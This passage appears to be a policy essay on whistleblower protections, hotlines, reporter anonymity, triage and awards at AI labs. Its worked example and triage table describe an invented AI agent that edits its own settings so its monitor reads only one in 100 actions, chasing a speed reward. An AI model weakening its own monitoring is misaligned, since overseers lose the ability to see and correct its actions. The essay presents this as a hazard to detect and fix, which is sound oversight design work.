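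Safety staff may also lack whistleblower protection because reporting dangerous test results is part of their job. An employer could argue that an evaluator's report is "duty speech" and doesn't count as whistleblowing. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends protecting duty speech explicitly. Otherwise, the law might protect an accountant who happens to learn of a dangerous result but not the evaluator hired to look for it.

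Lawmakers have repeatedly left outsiders unprotected. LawAI praised an early version of SB 53 for covering contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, but later amendments removed contractors, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the federal bill could miss evaluators contracted to test frontier models. Sayidali and colleagues add that current federal proposals leave out unpaid testers, whose access a company can cut off. A company can open its hotline to all these people without waiting for a new law, and can promise in its testing agreements not to withdraw access because of an honest report.

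People also need to know about the promise. In a March 2026 report cited by Sayidali and colleagues, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't realize this. The company should therefore name the hotline and the permitted outside recipients at the top of the agreement.

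### Who receives reports, and how they treat them

Ganz and Koch want the board to govern the internal channel, independently of executives and the legal team, and ideally staff could report directly to the board. Bullock and Arnold propose that outside reports go to a secure government hotline or office with set procedures for sharing and acting on them. Companies would have less reason to fear leaks, and officials would know in advance who should act.

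Beri and Baker propose a whistleblower office for the whole AI industry, with more staff than the SEC's whistleblower program. They cite criticism that the SEC program has only 30 to 50 people to sift tens of thousands of tips a year, which at 27,000 tips is 540 to 900 per person. They also suggest visas for foreign whistleblowers and witness protection after threats of violence, since at least four of the 30 people in their cases received death threats.

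Their most useful proposal for AI accidents may be an advice body that helps people decide whether they have reasonable cause to report. AIWI already runs a small service like this, Third Opinion, where insiders can anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information.

Recipients should separate the information needed to stop the danger from anything in the report that could help an attacker or a competitor. For example, if a report includes text that makes a model explain how to build a weapon, the engineer who pauses the model doesn't need to read that text. Only a few named specialists should have access to such material.

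Outsiders can also send anonymous reports. *Beware of insider trading whistleblower scams*, by the law firm BCLP, describes nearly identical reports sent to many public companies, each claiming that an unnamed supervisor had boasted about insider trading. The firm thinks the reports may have been hoaxes, and possibly the first step of a cyberattack. An AI company should open attachments on an isolated machine and compare the claims with its logs. It should punish a sender only if someone independent of the accused finds that the sender knew the report was untrue.

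Ganz and Koch would presume that any dismissal or demotion within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. A manager could avoid this presumption by waiting until day 91. Staff at private AI companies also often depend on share sales that the company controls, so a check on day 45 could miss the most expensive punishment, which is exclusion from a sale. The checks should continue through the next annual review and the next share sale.

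Many insiders don't know, understand or trust their company's channel, according to AIWI's *Call on AI Companies*. It could help if companies published figures on the reports they receive. A company worried that these figures might identify people could combine several years of reports.

### How many reports to expect

A hypothetical lab with 5,000 staff would receive about 83 reports a year at the median corporate rate, and 218 at the rate that only a quarter of organizations exceed. The share of these that would concern model safety is unknown, so the number of safety reports could vary widely.

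| Share about model safety | Reports a year at the median rate | Reports a year at the higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69% (product safety in the corporate data) | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 8 | 22 |
| 30% | 25 | 65 |
| 50% | 41 | 109 |

The figure in the first row is probably far too low for a company whose main product is a model, but even the highest figure is manageable. If every report takes eight hours to assess and a quarter need another 40 hours of investigation, 109 reports would take about 1,960 hours, a little more than one person's working year, and 25 reports would take about 450 hours.

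Keeping someone available at all hours would cost more than reading the reports. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one reader on duty throughout takes more than four full-time people. The lab could reduce this cost by training its existing on-call security staff to receive urgent reports and letting them wake a specialist.

### How well twelve people hide one

Suppose an anonymous report describes something in a log that only 12 people could have seen. If they are equally likely to have sent it, a manager who guesses has a 1 in 12 chance of being right. Timing and access records can change those odds by making some of the 12 more likely senders than others.

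| What the manager knows | Possible senders | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| 12 people could have seen the log | 12 | 8% |
| Only three had opened it when the report arrived | 3 | 33% |
| The report arrived after 40 people had read a summary | 40 | 2.5% |
| Only one person copied the passage the report quotes | 1 | Nearly 100% |

Waiting to report protects the reporter but leaves the danger in place. Reporting at once would be better, with the hotline hiding the time and wording of the report from the company's managers.

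Rewording a report can hide its author's style, but it hides little of what the content reveals. *ECHO* (2026) tested an attack on anonymous peer review and measured the clues in bits, where one bit halves the number of equally likely suspects. Content revealed 1.12 bits and style 0.43. After an AI system heavily rewrote the reviews, style revealed only 0.17 bits, but content still revealed 1.09. If clues of the same strength applied to our report and added up, they would shrink the group of 12 to the equivalent of about four people before rewriting and five afterward. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) similarly found that heavy rewriting removed over three quarters of one program's ability to recognize authors, but the topic could still point to the writer.

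Reporters who have published a lot, as many AI researchers have, are especially at risk of being identified from their writing. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) tested Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, on 34 stories by authors it rated as very familiar. The model named 32 of the authors from the original stories and an average of 27.5 from rewritten versions. A form with short factual fields would give such a model less writing to analyze than a free-form account, but the hotline should still keep the original report from anyone in the reporter's department.

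Pooling reports can help hide a reporter, but only if the pool includes teams that didn't report. If four teams of 12 each send one report, there are 48 suspects and four reporters, so a random guess still finds a reporter one time in 12. If only one team sent a report and the hotline asks all four to check their logs, the chance falls to one in 48.

Another kind of pooling holds a report until a second person makes the same complaint. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, explain that this spares people from going first. But suppose each of the 12 has an independent 10% chance of reporting. There is a 72% chance of at least one report but only a 34% chance of at least two, so the lab would miss more than half of the events it could have learned about. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, found a similar problem at a Bangladeshi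 clothing manufacturer. In teams with at least one victim of harassment, the chance of a second was between 8% and 17%, depending on the type of harassment. Holding reports may suit complaints about a manager's habits, but it would be reckless when the report is about a model that is still running.

An investigation can also reveal that someone reported. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, propose that an auditor add random noise to the number of reports about each company or team, then audit the one with the highest noisy count. Nobody can then be sure that a report caused an audit. Their privacy limit, δ, is the most that one report can change the probability of any pattern of audits. If δ is 0.1, a manager who thinks there is a 50% chance that someone filed a particular report can use the audits to guess correctly at most 55% of the time,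 up from 50%.

The limit that protects reporters also prevents any one report from raising the chance of an audit by more than ten percentage points. The method therefore suits routine audits of teams that attract many reports, but can't be used for a single urgent warning. Richter and Kusner tested it only in simulations, and it doesn't stop access logs or very narrow audits from revealing who reported.

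For a narrow audit, the lab could question all 12 people for the same length of time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests equal-length visits for all employees so that whistleblowers don't stand out, but calls this impractical at very large companies. Half an hour per person would take six hours for these 12 people, compared with 2,500 hours for the whole staff.

Random noise works better in staff surveys, where nobody has to act on a single answer. Boudreau and colleagues recorded a random subset of answers as complaints, so a recorded "yes" didn't prove that the worker had complained. Reports of physical harassment rose from 1.5% to nearly 6%, while leaving out workers' team names made no significant difference. Our lab could ask whether staff had seen a danger that nobody reported, and record a random 20% of all answers as "yes" regardless of what people said. If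 28% of the recorded answers were "yes", the true share would be (28 − 20) ÷ 80, or 10%.

### Which reports to investigate

A simple rule for triage is to investigate when

probability of harm × harm avoided > cost of checking.

Suppose a thorough investigation takes 40 hours at $200 an hour, or $8,000.

| Report | Probability of harm if nobody acts | Harm avoided | Expected benefit | Investigate? |
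|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent changed its monitor's settings | 2% | $10 million | $200,000 | Yes |
| The same claim, anonymous and vague | 0.5% | $10 million | $50,000 | Yes |
| An internal chatbot gives wrong holiday dates | 60% | $5,000 | $3,000 | No; tell the team that runs it |

For a $10 million harm, the investigation is justified at any probability above 0.08%. An anonymous report may deserve a lower probability than a named one, but that should rarely change the decision when the harm is large. Company directors seem to give anonymity too much weight. University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010) describes research in which members of audit committees, who oversee a company's accounts, often chose not to investigate even very serious anonymous allegations, but devoted significant resources to identical allegations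 from named people.

Stopping a model can cost far more than investigating a report about it. Suppose pausing a large training run for a day costs $500,000. A 2% chance of a $10 million harm doesn't justify the pause, because the expected harm is $200,000. Checking the run's log takes an hour and costs $200. If the log supports the report and raises the probability to 20%, the expected harm becomes $2 million, and the lab should pause the run. Triage should begin with the cheapest check that could change the decision.

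The rule is weakest for catastrophes, because nobody can reliably estimate a one-in-a-million chance, and a large enough harm would justify investigating any report, however unlikely. The lab could list a few events, such as tampering with a monitor, that always get the first check within an hour, and rank the rest by expected benefit per hour of work.

### What to pay

*Certified Safe* (2024) called for federal protections and rewards for staff at frontier AI companies, and Beri and Baker propose paying them a percentage of the penalty. SB 53 doesn't pay awards, but its penalties suggest how large they might be. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. An award of 10% to 30% of that maximum would be $100,000 to $300,000.

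The largest award for one violation would have covered 15% of the nearly $2 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI. Even the entire $1 million penalty would not have covered that loss. The amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Under the earlier limit, the same 10% to 30% share would have been worth $1 million to $3 million.

Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. The maximum award would therefore be worth about one year's equity for an engineer on median pay.

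Other kinds of support may be worth more. Suppose reporting gives an insider a 50% chance of losing $2 million in equity, an expected loss of $1 million.

| Support | Assumption | Expected value to the insider |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of a $1 million penalty | 10% chance of a penalty | $30,000 |
| Fixed payment of $250,000 for a confirmed warning | 40% chance of confirmation | $100,000 |
| Fund for legal costs | Recovers the equity in 30% of cases | $300,000 |
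| Fund that repays half of any loss | Always pays | $500,000 |
| Legal protection of equity | Prevents or reverses the loss in 80% of cases | $800,000 |

The probabilities are invented. Equity protection would be worth less than the repayment fund if it worked in fewer than half of cases, but the percentage award would still be the worst option even if a penalty were three times as likely.

*AI and integrity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes repaying half and argues that losing some money is easier to accept than losing a fortune. A fund would need a rule for valuing shares in a private company, and some people might falsely claim to have left over safety.

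Equity protection costs taxpayers little and applies even if nobody broke a law. Sayidali and colleagues say that one sentence in a federal bill could explicitly define taking back equity as retaliation. The need is clear in California, where whistleblowers who sue under SB 53 can obtain only court orders and lawyers' fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025). Equity protection should come first, with a legal fund to help insiders enforce it. A modest fixed payment could then reward early warnings. Evaluators should not receive it for results they already have a duty to report, because it might tempt them to save those results for the hotline.

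### One near miss from start to finish

At 2:10 one morning, an AI agent that prepares training data at our invented lab edits a settings file. The agent's monitoring system now reads one in 100 of its actions instead of all of them. At 9:40 a contractor who maintains the data software notices the change in the log and mentions it in the team's chat. The team leader thinks it is a software fault and suggests looking into it after next week's product launch.

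The contractor isn't sure the leader is wrong, but fills in the hotline's form at 11:00. The report can go to a colleague trained to take reports, an office that answers to the board, or an independent body outside the lab. The contractor chooses the office and leaves out their name. The form has fields for which model was involved, when it happened, where the log is and whether the agent is still running. It also carries a warning that anyone who has already raised the concern may be easy to identify.

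An on-call engineer opens the log at 11:20, confirms the change and pauses the agent at 11:50. The time to action is 50 minutes, though the agent had been running almost unmonitored for more than nine hours. The engineer thanks the contractor through the message system and asks whether anyone had edited the file by hand. That afternoon, the contractor replies that nobody on the team had.

Over the next four days, investigators spend half an hour talking to each of the 12 people with access to the log, and search the records of similar agents. They find two more cases. The agents' instructions rewarded speed, monitoring slowed them down, and the settings file was in a folder they could edit. Engineers move the file, remove the agents' permission to change it and add an alarm for any drop in monitoring.

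The office classifies the event as a near miss and doesn't discipline the team leader, whose explanation was mistaken but honest. On day 14 it tells the contractor what it found and what has changed. The lab's lawyers aren't sure whether the event meets California's definition of a critical safety incident, so the lab reports it to the state voluntarily. Without naming the lab, the independent body then advises other developers to check whether their agents can edit monitoring settings.

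The case closes on day 30, but the office still has to watch for retaliation against someone it can't name, so it reviews what happens to all 12 people over the next year. When the team leader proposes not to renew the contractor's contract in month four, someone outside the department asks for written reasons and compares them with earlier assessments. The chat message had probably revealed who sent the report, so this review protects the contractor more than anonymity does.

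### Would ordinary discussion work better?

Many engineers would say the contractor needed a better team leader more than a hotline. Colleagues can look at a log together in minutes, argue about what it means and fix the fault without accusing anyone. Under OpenAI's policy, ordinary discussion is also the preferred first step for safety concerns. A formal channel may make a small question feel like an allegation, and the Journal of Accountancy described research showing that the way companies run fraud-reporting programs can make employees less willing to report.

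Most people prefer to talk to someone they know. The Ethics Resource Center (2010), an American research group, found that only 3% of internal reports of misconduct went to company hotlines. If a lab's staff raise 1,000 concerns a year and take 970 of them to colleagues or managers, a hotline would receive only 30 and might seem hardly worth having.

But if ordinary discussion resolves 95% of those 970 concerns, about 49 remain, which is more than the 30 that reached the hotline. The remaining concerns probably include many that a manager had a reason to ignore. Discussion can also stay within a team, as some of OpenAI's warning signs did before the Hugging Face break-in.

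The lab can keep discussion as the normal first step and use the hotline for concerns that discussion leaves unresolved. If a safety concern raised in chat has no answer by the end of the next working day, software could offer to turn it into a report. Staff could also press a button to report anything urgent immediately. Each year, the lab could check a sample of old chat messages against its logs. If discussion had already dealt with nearly all the real dangers, the hotline could stay small.
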